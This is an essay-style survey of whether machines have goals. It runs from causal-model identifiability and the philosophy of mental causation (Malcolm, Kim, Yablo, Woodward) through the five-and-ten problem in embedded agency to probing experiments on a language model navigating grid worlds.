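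In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, to give as many patients as possible a good outcome. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40 per cent of the patients it has seen. Suppose doctors now use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that agree perfectly about the earlier patients. The models imply these rates of good outcomes:

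| Patients | Model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | Both | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug | First | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug | Second | 80% | 40% |

Data from the earlier patients show how well the treatments work when blood pressure is naturally good, but not how the other patients would respond once a drug had improved theirs. Two AIs with the same goal and the same past behaviour can therefore choose differently for the new patients. One that has learned the first model will choose B, and one that has learned the second will choose A.

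Bellot and colleagues also proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In this example, the observer can rule out one treatment only if its best case is worse than the other's worst case. At worst, B helps only the 40 per cent of patients who had both good blood pressure and a good outcome with B. At best, A helps the 20 per cent who had both with A, plus the 60 per cent whose blood pressure the drug improves. That total of 80 per cent is higher than B's 40, so the observer cannot rule out A. If nearly all the earlier patients had had good blood pressure, the range of possibilities would be much narrower. Bellot and colleagues also showed that nobody can infer from behaviour alone whether an AI regards its decisions as fair or harmful.

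### Stones, black holes and kinds of cheese

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of its examples are variations on the corridor in which MacDermott and colleagues placed a mouse and some cheese.

In one example, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so nothing it could do would bring it closer to the cheese, and lying still is optimal. This shows that behaving optimally is not enough for having a goal. It does not refute MacDermott and colleagues' measure, which gives a score of zero for any goal that a system cannot affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may rule out the stone. Kenton and colleagues' test also excludes it.

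In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether this mouse has the goal of reaching the black hole depends on how we model its choices. If utility depends only on ending up in the hole, every policy does equally well and the mouse scores zero. If it also depends on the route, the score may be higher. The measure therefore depends on which variables we choose, as MacDermott and colleagues had acknowledged. An experimenter can learn more by intervening. If the experimenter shrinks the hole until one end of the corridor is safe, a mouse that wants to avoid the hole can go to that end.

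The hardest problem for all three replies is granularity, or how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only the protein, and it might want it now or be willing to wait. These goals usually lead to the same moves. Penalising complexity favours the broader goal, which may be the wrong one, and excluding actions does not help. An intervention can separate two of these goals if the experimenter can make them conflict, for instance by offering cream cheese, but there will always be further distinctions that nobody has tested. Granularity therefore prevents all three replies from identifying one exact goal, but it does not undermine the looser claim that the mouse wants some kind of cheese and is not simply trying to turn right.

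Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks do not encode their goals directly, though they acknowledge that the type of classifier may explain the result. The experiment is weak evidence for their view. A network's weights determine how it sorts its inputs, so running it on some examples would probably have revealed its task. The weights therefore almost certainly contained the information that the classifiers failed to extract.

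### Does dependence on a frame make goals unreal?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, by which they mean a set of prior choices. They adopt a common account on which an agent meets four conditions, and find a choice behind each:

- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
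- An agent is the source of its own actions. A wall does not cause its own fall when a wrecking ball hits it, but in general the answer depends on which causal variables we include.
- An agent has a goal. We need some principle for dismissing the idea that a rock's goal is to convince everyone that it is a rock.
- An agent adapts. A fixed rule that links inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

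Abel and colleagues offer this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of it, writing that their test identifies agents only relative to a choice of variables.

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both of the passenger's speeds are facts, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Agency does not yet have such a rule, because Abel and colleagues leave open how to define frames mathematically and how to choose between them.

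An example from Kenton and colleagues shows that people can still be wrong about agency. In some learning systems, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. A detailed model contains two agents, since the actor tries to act on the critic's predictions and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser model contains a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. They reject another detailed model, in which only the critic is an agent, because it implies that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

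Once we have fixed a frame's boundary and variables, we can test by experiment whether a system adapts. But someone could choose a rule about which goals are meaningful just to get the answer they wanted. Abel and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, which seems too strong. One reasonable rule borrows projectability from Dennett's account of real patterns, and accepts a goal only if it also predicts behaviour in new conditions. For the CoinRun agent, "move right" passes this test and "reach the coin" fails, regardless of which answer someone wanted.

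## Whether a complete mechanical explanation leaves work for a purpose

We can sometimes predict a robot's behaviour in new conditions from its goal, yet the goal can still seem to have no effect on that behaviour. An engineer who knows every circuit can explain each turn of the wheels without mentioning the goal. If that explanation leaves nothing out, it is hard to see what the goal contributes. Philosophers developed this worry about people, with nerves and muscles in place of circuits.

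### Malcolm's ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a future theory of the nervous system that could predict every bodily movement except those caused by outside forces. Its laws would have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in state *q*, it makes movement *m*", and none would mention a purpose. If the wind blew a man's hat onto a roof and he climbed a ladder, we would say he climbed it to get his hat back. The theory would explain his climb by the states of his nerves that made his muscles contract. Malcolm asked whether both explanations could be true.

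Malcolm rejected the suggestion that the everyday explanation depends on the neural one, the way a law linking missed meals to hunger might depend on a law about starved cells. He considered the principle that a man who wants his hat, and believes he must climb a ladder to get it, will climb unless something interferes. If nothing interfered and the man still stayed on the ground, we would conclude that he did not want the hat. The principle is true because of what "want" means, so it cannot depend on facts about nerves, and no experiment on nerves could refute it. A neural theory could show at most that the principle never applies, because nobody wants anything.

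Malcolm thought a complete mechanical theory of behaviour would imply that intentions have no effect on what people do. If a man's neural states were enough to move him up a ladder, he would have gone up in the same way without any intention to fetch his hat. His intention would have no more effect than the hand of someone who turns a doorknob just as a hidden motor, unconnected to the knob, opens the door. Malcolm added that intentions that never affected behaviour would not be intentions.

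Malcolm granted that the mechanistic theory might be true, but argued that nobody could consistently assert it. Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserted the theory would be a counterexample to it. For this reason, he did not conclude that purposes are unreal.

The weak step is the claim that the man would have climbed in the same way without the intention, which follows only if the intention could have been missing while his neural states stayed the same. The maze planner, which searches for a path to a stored target, shows why that may be impossible. Its circuits determine every move, but it would not have made the same moves without target 3, because a different target would have put its circuits in a different state. Malcolm considered a similar reply, that the intention is identical with a neural state, and objected that it makes no sense to look for an intention's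 location in the brain. Engineers can locate the planner's target in its memory, so the objection does not apply to machines. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved his central claim.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim (1990), in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, returned to Malcolm's question and gave a milder answer. Kim's principle was that no event has more than one complete and independent explanation. This allows both explanations of the climb if one is incomplete or depends on the other. *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016) reports that Kim at first accepted mental causes that depend on physical ones, but later excluded them because the physical cause is sufficient by itself.

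The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the later argument as a conflict between four principles, each of which seems true by itself:

- Mental causation: some events have mental causes. A student may want to impress a teacher and yet ask a question only because she wants to know the answer. The difference between having a reason and acting on it seems to be a difference in what causes the act.
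- Completeness: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Physiologists have traced many movements to nerves and muscles, and have never needed a separate mental force to fill a gap.
- Distinctness: mental causes are not the same things as physical causes. Humans and sharks can both be hungry for fish, although different neural activity underlies their hunger.
- Exclusion: an event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when lightning and a dropped match start the same fire.

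Suppose that Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. Completeness implies that something in her brain was sufficient for the movement of her arm, and distinctness implies that her desire was something else. It follows by exclusion that the desire did not cause the movement. The exception for coincidences does not help, because her desire depends on her brain and is not an independent cause. We also cannot say that the desire at least caused her next thought, since the state of her brain at that later moment already fixes what she is thinking. The same argument applies to a robot if we replace the desire with its goal and the brain with its circuits.

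The exclusion principle needs the most defence. Kim argued that if people's actions regularly had two sufficient causes, there would be an enormous number of coincidences. This is a good argument against an immaterial soul that happens to cause the same actions as the brain. It is weaker against a desire that depends on the brain, because the dependence explains why the two causes always occur together.

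### Rosenberg's conclusion

Alex Rosenberg accepts the conclusion that Malcolm thought nobody could assert. In *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), he argues that physics fixes all the facts and that purposes are not among them. On this view, Darwin showed only how blind variation and selection make living things look purposeful, not that they have purposes. Rosenberg says the same about human plans. A plan has to be about something, and he holds that no clump of neurons is about anything. If some neurons stood for Paris, another part of the brain would have to interpret them that way, and that part would need an interpreter too. He concludes that the feeling that we act for purposes is an illusion.

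The regress of interpreters argument is not convincing for machines. The planner's stored 3 stands for square 3 because of how the search uses it, so nothing has to interpret it. Rosenberg could reply that a real purpose requires more than this mechanism, but people who ascribe goals to robots rarely claim more. The completeness of physics does not make temperature illusory, so to conclude that purposes are illusory, Rosenberg also needs the premise that purposes, unlike temperature, cannot be identified with anything physical.

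### Goals that no mechanism replaces

Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback) defended the opposite view in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He argued that some behaviour may obey laws that mention its goal. Under such a law, an animal does something because its goal requires that action in its situation. For example, a hungry cat might take whichever route it needs to reach its food. The requirement is a present fact about the cat and its surroundings, so the law involves no backward causation, but we cannot state the law without mentioning the food as a goal. Taylor held that only research could show whether such laws rest on deeper ones that mention no goals. If they do not, explanation by goals is basic and the search for an underlying mechanism will fail.

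This position was reasonable in 1964, when psychologists were still trying to explain how rats learn mazes by linking stimuli to responses. Neuroscience has since made it less plausible for animals. It is false of a robot whose wiring we know, because we can work out from the wiring and the floor plan that the robot will take the route it needs. Taylor also asked, in *How is mechanism conceivable?* (2012), whether a neurophysiological account of behaviour has to be mechanistic. If it does not, the science of the brain could be complete and still include purposes.

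Tugby argues that attempts to replace goals with mechanistic terms are circular. A dog trapped in a cave paws at the door, but nobody ever opens it. Since the dog never gets out, a reductionist has to define its goal by saying that it would have left if the door had opened. But if it were freezing outside, the dog might feel the cold and stay. We could add "provided that its goal did not change", but that uses the concept we are trying to define. Adding "in ideal conditions" is also circular, because those are conditions in which nothing changes or blocks the dog's goal.

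Tugby concludes that the dog has an irreducible power directed at getting out. He admits that some goals do not fit this account easily. For example, someone might try to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, but it is hard to believe that anyone has a power to do that.

The circle is a serious problem for anyone who defines goals by behaviour, but less so for someone who can look inside the system. The robot would reach square 3 if nothing blocked it because of the planner's stored target and search, and we can describe the target and search without the word "goal". Tugby also allows that higher-level powers may depend on lower-level ones without reducing to them. This concession brings back Kim's argument, because the lower-level powers would then be enough to produce the behaviour. Tugby answers that we would lose explanations if we could mention only the properties that physics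 describes, since an account of moving electrons and protons is unlikely to explain what the thymus does.

### Causes at the right level of detail

Hilary Putnam made a similar point in 1975 with an example that involves no purposes. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why: the peg and the board are rigid, and each face of the peg measures 15/16 × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole. In principle, someone could also show that no push takes the peg through by calculating the path of every particle in the peg and the board. The geometric explanation is better, and unlike the particle paths, it also explains why a brass peg of the same size would not fit.

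The peg shows that a less detailed explanation can be better, but shape is still a physical property, and Kim could accept the example. Stephen Yablo's 1992 argument is more directly about causes. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including what the effect required and leaving out details that made no difference. The proportional cause of the peck is therefore the triangle's being red. Red and scarlet do not compete to cause the peck, because being scarlet is a way of being red. Yablo thought mental states are related to brain states in much the same way.

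If the pigeon had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the proportional cause. So the right level of detail depends on what the pigeon has learned, not only on which description is convenient.

### Two robots and a charger

On James Woodward's interventionist account, one variable causes another if changing the first, while holding other variables fixed, would change the second. Two robots that return to a charger show how this applies to goals. A lamp on the charger flashes 10 times a second, and a lamp on a cupboard across the room flashes 20 times a second.

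The analogue robot has a light sensor on each side, behind a filter that passes only signals of 10 flashes a second. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. If the charger is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns left. The digital robot has a single rotating sensor and a chip that stores the number 10. The chip finds the direction in which light flashing at that rate is strongest and steers the robot that way.

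| Change | Where both robots end up |
|---|---|
| None | Charger, at the north wall |
| Thicker wires or a faster chip | Charger, at the north wall |
| Charger moved to the east wall | Charger, at the east wall |
| Filter or stored number changed to 20 | Cupboard |
| Steering reversed | Away from the charger |

The wiring can change within limits without changing the destination, but the change in the last row exceeds those limits. Moving the charger changes both robots' routes, although neither wiring diagram changes. Someone with only the diagrams would have to trace the light through two different circuits to find the new routes, while anyone who knows that both robots are heading for the charger can predict at once where they will stop.

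However, moving the charger shows only that its position affects the robots. A mechanist already accepts this, because light from the charger is an input to the circuits. The change in the fourth row is a better test of whether the goal is a cause, because it alters what the robots are heading for without changing the room. This change is physically different in each robot, but the result is the same.

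The same approach helps with a puzzle of Malcolm's, in which a technician controls a boy's movements through the boy's nervous system. Malcolm supposed that we could not tell by watching whether the boy was running after a ball. We could tell more by moving the ball, because a boy who wants it will change direction, unlike one steered along a fixed route. If the technician steers him towards the ball wherever it goes, the purpose of the running is the technician's.

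Christian List and Peter Menzies concluded in 2009 that a goal can exclude the detailed mechanism as a cause, which reverses Kim's conclusion, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They count something as a cause only if the effect would occur with it and would not occur without it. The robot's goal of reaching the charger passes this test, because the robot would have ended up elsewhere with another target. The exact thickness of its wires fails, because the robot would still have reached the charger with slightly thicker ones. The thickness may matter for the exact curve that the robot follows, however, so what counts as a cause depends on which feature of the behaviour we want to explain.

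### Kim's rejoinder

Kim could accept every row of the table and still deny that the goal is a cause. For Kim, a cause is "something that produces, or generates, or brings about its effects". In the analogue robot, light produces a current, the filter passes it and the current turns a wheel. The goal produces none of these effects. It groups together circuits that differ physically but lead to the same place, which is convenient for prediction. Kim compared this kind of dependence to the way a cut depends on the knife's shadow. Without the shadow there would have been no cut, but the shadow did not do the cutting.

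An interventionist can reply that the shadow fails the test, because the knife still cuts when a second lamp removes its shadow. But we can't change the goal separately in this way, because changing what a robot is heading for means changing its filter or its stored number. Michael Baumgartner objected on these grounds that intervening on a mental state requires holding its physical basis fixed, which is never possible. Woodward answered that we need not hold the physical basis fixed if it can't stay fixed when the mental state changes. This is sensible experimental practice, since nobody who changes a stored number worries about also changing the transistors that hold it. It will not persuade Kim, who would say that the transistors caused the robot's movement.

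According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics argue that Kim's idea of production does not appear in contemporary physics. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, argues that the premises of the exclusion argument do not fit well with any systematic view of causation.

The argument may also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) notes that it threatens every property that different physical systems can realise in different ways, including those that biologists and geologists study. It also threatens the wiring diagram. A wire can be copper or aluminium, so "the left sensor drives the right wheel" would add nothing once we had described the atoms. Kim could answer that in this robot the connection is just some copper, but then we can also say that its goal is just a filter tuned to 10 flashes a second.

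In *The Identity Theory as a Solution to the Exclusion Problem*, Robb (2013) defends a reply of this kind, on which every mental property is a physical property. The properties that cause effects are particular instances, and one instance can be both mental and physical. Critics respond that the question returns in another form, because we can ask whether the filter turns the robot because it is a goal or only because it is a filter.

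### Which principle to give up

Since the four principles conflict, everyone has to reject at least one of them.

| Philosopher | Principle rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenberg | Mental causation | Nobody acts for a reason |
| Charles Taylor, if goal laws are basic | Completeness | Physiology has a gap that nobody has found |
| Kim, Robb | Distinctness | They must explain what the two robots have in common |
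| Yablo, Woodward | Exclusion | A cause need not add a push of its own |

Tugby's view belongs with Yablo's and Woodward's if the dog's power to leave the cave depends on its brain and muscles, and with Taylor's if it does not.

Completeness is not in dispute for a deterministic machine, so someone who thinks a robot's goal affects its behaviour must give up distinctness or exclusion. Exclusion seems easier to give up, because it also conflicts with how we think about ordinary causes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both cause her pain, and we don't ordinarily think that one being a cause rules out the other.

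## How a deterministic program can choose

Even if a robot's goal helps cause its movements, the robot may not be choosing anything. Maximising utility means comparing options and taking the best, but a given state and input determine the one action a deterministic program will take. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask what it could mean to say that something "would happen" if such a program selected a different action.

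### Options inside a computation

Suppose the delivery robot's forecast gives an 80 per cent chance that the bridge will stay dry. Its expected-utility program then does the following:

1. Suppose the output is "bridge". The expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.
2. Suppose the output is "road". The expected utility is 0.7.
3. Output the move with the larger number.

The program lists the bridge and the road as options and calculates a number for each. It can do this even if only one future is physically possible. Given this forecast, it would output "bridge" every time. The calculation for the road still matters, because if the result had been 0.9, the program would have output "road".

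In *Possibility and Could-ness*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) explains the word "could" by what a search like this has to keep track of. A simple planner keeps a list of the states it has found a way to reach. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley as reachable too. It has to label its own basic actions as reachable from the start, or it would have nothing to search through. Yudkowsky thinks "I could do it" is how this label feels from the inside.

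On this account, people mistake the label for a feature of the world. They hear that physics allows only one future and conclude that all their actions but one are impossible. Yudkowsky replies that someone could jump off a cliff if they wanted to, even if their brain will never produce that want and it is therefore physically impossible that they will jump.

Yudkowsky also claims that a decision algorithm cannot work by directly outputting the only action it can output. Somebody had to fill in the robot's stored table of routes, by comparing the routes or by trial and error. The comparison therefore took place earlier, even though the robot seems to output its only possible action directly when it uses the table.

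### "Could have done otherwise"

Yudkowsky's "if they wanted to" belongs to a tradition that Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace to David Hume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the idea as a formula: S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A. Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, have used it to answer the argument that determinism rules out free action because acting freely requires being able to do otherwise. On the conditional reading, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if she had wanted to. This is consistent with determinism, which fixes only what follows from the actual past, not what would have followed from a different one.

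The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) judges that this analysis "failed decisively". In its example, a girl called Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. The analysis implies that she was able to pick up the blond puppy, because she would have done so if she had wanted to, but she could not have wanted to. The analysis can also fail in the other direction, by denying an ability that someone has. A skilled golfer who misses an easy putt by a fluke did try to sink it, yet we might still say that the golfer was able to.

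A program can be in Danielle's position. Suppose a fault makes the robot score the road at 0 whatever the forecast. It would still take the road if the road scored higher than the bridge, but no forecast can make the road score higher. A robot without the fault takes the road whenever the forecast is 60 per cent or lower. A better test of whether a program has an option is therefore whether some input it can receive would make it take that option.

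This test will not satisfy incompatibilists, who ask whether the robot could have taken the road given the same forecast, stored values and past. A deterministic program could not have, but it can compare options without that ability, and a robot that sometimes took the road when the bridge scored higher would choose worse. Whether moral responsibility requires more than comparing options is a separate question.

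### Teleology and determinism

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued in 1943 that teleology, in their sense of control by an error signal, "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". This was their answer to people who thought that goals conflict with determinism.

Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, agree that there is no conflict but think that goals do require a kind of freedom. Squirrels eat most acorns, and lions miss more gazelles than they catch. If lions never missed, we would have no reason to say that they try. Goal-directed things seem to need alternative outcomes, which determinism seems to rule out. Babcock and McShea reply that freedom is always freedom from something in particular. In their theory, it is freedom from the larger field that guides a thing, and it comes in three kinds:

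- Lateral freedom comes from collisions with things of about the same size, as when a grain of sand knocks a bacterium off its path towards food.
- Field-overlap freedom comes from a second field, as when wind blows a beach ball upstream against a river's current.
- Autonomous freedom comes from inside. A bacterium tumbles at intervals and sets off in a new direction that the food does not determine.

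A self-driving car can be free in this sense and still be fully determined. Satellite navigation guides it along a route, but its own sensors and steering make it swerve around a pothole. The swerve has a complete deterministic explanation, but it is independent of the navigation system and looks like noise at that system's level. Babcock and McShea contrast this car with one that has no sensors or navigation, only a stored set of directions for every route between a thousand origins and a thousand destinations. The second car has none of the three freedoms, and it is not goal-directed because it cannot correct its course after a pothole knocks it to one side.

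The comparison is a good argument that determinism does not prevent a system from having goals, because both cars are equally determined and only one corrects its course. We can learn less from it about choice, because on Babcock and McShea's account a bus passenger has lateral freedom from the bus when another passenger bumps into them, although they chose nothing. Babcock and McShea connect only autonomous freedom with compatibilism, and they expect incompatibilists to object that they have changed the meaning of "freedom". The possibility of failure may not require freedom. When we say that a lion might have missed, we may mean only that lions like it do miss when the gazelle is faster or the grass is shorter.

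### The five-and-ten problem

The robot's program calculates what follows from each move without considering how it will itself behave. Choice is harder to explain for a program that can read its own source code and prove things about what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. A second program, the universe, pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent can read both programs and works as follows:

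1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*.
2. If the search finds one, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, even though we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten.

The explanation depends on two facts about logic. In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. And according to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that P would be true if P were provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

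□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The search will then find a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the five.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the universe pays 5 for the five. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the ten.
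4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this from the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The search therefore finds a proof of P, and the agent takes the five.

The agent has made no logical error. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the ten. "If I take the ten, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, and note that the agent cannot avoid the problem by thinking for longer.

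*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* questions whether an agent could prove how its own search will end. But step 2 requires only a conditional claim, that if a proof of P exists, the search will find it or another proof that also leads to the agent taking the five. The search has to stop eventually, but a version of Löb's theorem covers proofs of limited length.

The result does depend on how the agent searches. Suppose it looks for a proof about each bill separately and then takes the better one. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that the argument then works only if the agent knows enough about the order of its search. It must know, for instance, that it would find a proof that the ten pays 0 before a proof that the ten pays anything else. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent asks what would follow if its algorithm always followed a given policy.)

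If the agent tries short proofs first, it will take the 10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But Vladimir Slepnev points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this can easily fail. If the universe does a long calculation before paying out the 10, the genuine proof gets longer, while the spurious one doesn't need to include the calculation.

Agents that use probabilities have a related problem. To find the value of taking the ten, such an agent divides the probability that it takes the ten and gets a given result by the probability that it takes the ten. If it is certain that it will take the five, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined.

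### Repairs and their costs

One remedy is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, since hardware can fail. This avoids dividing by zero but does not guarantee sensible answers. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would then be insane, which would be a bad reason for always going left.

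The agent could instead try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. It will make some bad moves this way, and the results can mislead it. Suppose the agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. It might get away with a single random theft, but the interviewer would reject it if its policy were to steal.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) uses a rule due to Vladimir Nesov, known as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that the agent will not take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. If the system proved that taking the ten pays 0, it could also prove that the agent does not take the ten, because the universe's code lets it prove that taking the ten pays 10. The agent would then take the ten, and the system would have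 proved something false. A system that proves only truths therefore never proves that taking the ten pays 0, and the agent correctly compares 5 with 10.

The rule needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen adds that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its own code. But he also proved that, for a simple class of agents, the only search strategy that guarantees the best result is to check first whether each action leads to the best possible outcome, which has the same effect as playing chicken.

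Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches in this way, and find that it can misjudge other programs. Suppose High is worth 3, Med is worth 2 and Low is worth 1, and we ask the agent which output would be best for a program that always outputs Low. The search may return Med, because the program provably never outputs Med, so "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is trivially provable.

A comment on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* suggests another repair, in which the agent ignores its own code when it evaluates an action. It replaces the code with "take the five", works out the payoff, and then does the same for the ten. This gives the right answer here, but it again treats the agent as separate from the rest of the world, which causes problems if the world contains a copy of the agent.

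Soares and Fallenstein describe two identical programs that must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If an agent changes only its own action and assumes that its partner cooperates with probability *p*, it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by cooperating. Many decision theorists consider defection rational even here. To avoid defecting, the agent would have to replace its code in every copy, including any in another programming language, and nobody has given a general method for finding them all.

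Finally, one could change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. This would block the spurious proof, but the theorem follows from standard principles, so such a logic has to give up or restrict one that most models of agents assume. It also would not supply a value to replace 0/0 when an agent is certain to take the five.

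### The view from inside

Demski and Garrabrant use the problem to show how unclear it is what "if I did otherwise" means for a system that is part of the world it reasons about. They are not worried that intelligent machines will really leave ten-dollar bills behind. An outside observer can easily answer the question by swapping in a program that takes the ten and seeing that it gets 10. But the observer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the difficulty.

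The five-and-ten agent has a complete mechanistic description of itself and its universe. That description determines what the agent will do, but if the agent is certain to take the five, every statement about what happens if it takes the ten is trivially true. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing goals to machines came from limits on what we can know and compute, whereas this agent goes wrong because of what it can prove about itself. To choose well, it has to treat both actions as available until it has compared them, as Yudkowsky's planner does. An ordinary line of deterministic code can do this, but nobody has found a version that works in every case.

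People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the ten may have to suppose something absurd, such as that they have gone blind, to imagine taking the five. They still conclude that taking the five would be worse, and take the ten. An agent that is about to take the five can make equally absurd predictions about the ten that keep it from seeing its mistake.

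## What has been found inside trained networks

An engineer can find the maze planner's target because a programmer decided where to store it, but nobody decides where a trained network stores anything. Researchers can inspect only the network's weights and its activations, the numbers its units produce for a particular input. To support the view that a goal is an inner state, they have to read the goal from the activations and redirect the network by changing them, including in new situations. Several experiments meet some of these conditions, although Chalmers's proposal to read attitudes from a system's workings is more ambitious than anything researchers have done so far.

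### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model. The model received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal square, and chose one move at a time. The 300 generated grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from completely open to maze-like. Arghal and colleagues ran the model ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

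The model made more mistakes on harder grids. The share of its moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent in open grids to 66.6 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues also reflected grids, rotated them, exchanged rows with columns, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes left the grids equally difficult and made no significant difference to the model's accuracy. A model with a fixed habit of moving in one direction, like the CoinRun agent, would probably have done worse after some of them.

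Other grids had a locked door in the way, so the model had to fetch a key first, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. Only about 3 per cent of its moves in these grids were off the shortest route, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs.

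Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be partly responsible. Even for grids with no door, it included a long explanation of how keys and doors work and an instruction to pick up the key before trying to open a door. Whatever the cause, "reach the goal square by the shortest route" predicts nearly all the moves in the grids without a door, and a slight attraction to keys predicts most of the rest.

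Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning, then trained probes on them to identify what was at each square. On 11-by-11 grids, a probe that was itself a small neural network identified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, while a linear probe identified 39.1 per cent. The neural network probe usually found the goal but also marked some neighbouring squares as the goal, and it was poor at finding walls. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction for the position of the goal or of the model was less than two squares off on average.

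Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activations from before reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. After reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5 per cent of the time but did worse on the first five. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75 to 60 per cent. Reasoning therefore seems to replace a rough map and a rough route with a decision about the next step. The evidence for a longer plan is weaker than for the next move. Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1 per cent of the time, but it is easy to beat because shortest routes often continue in a straight line and never double back.

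Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it seemed to believe. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. Some of this agreement is probably chance, because on grids with few walls two of the four moves often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can look right on a map that puts the goal slightly out of place. The figure was highest on these grids, at 88 per cent. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did (87 per cent against 82.5).

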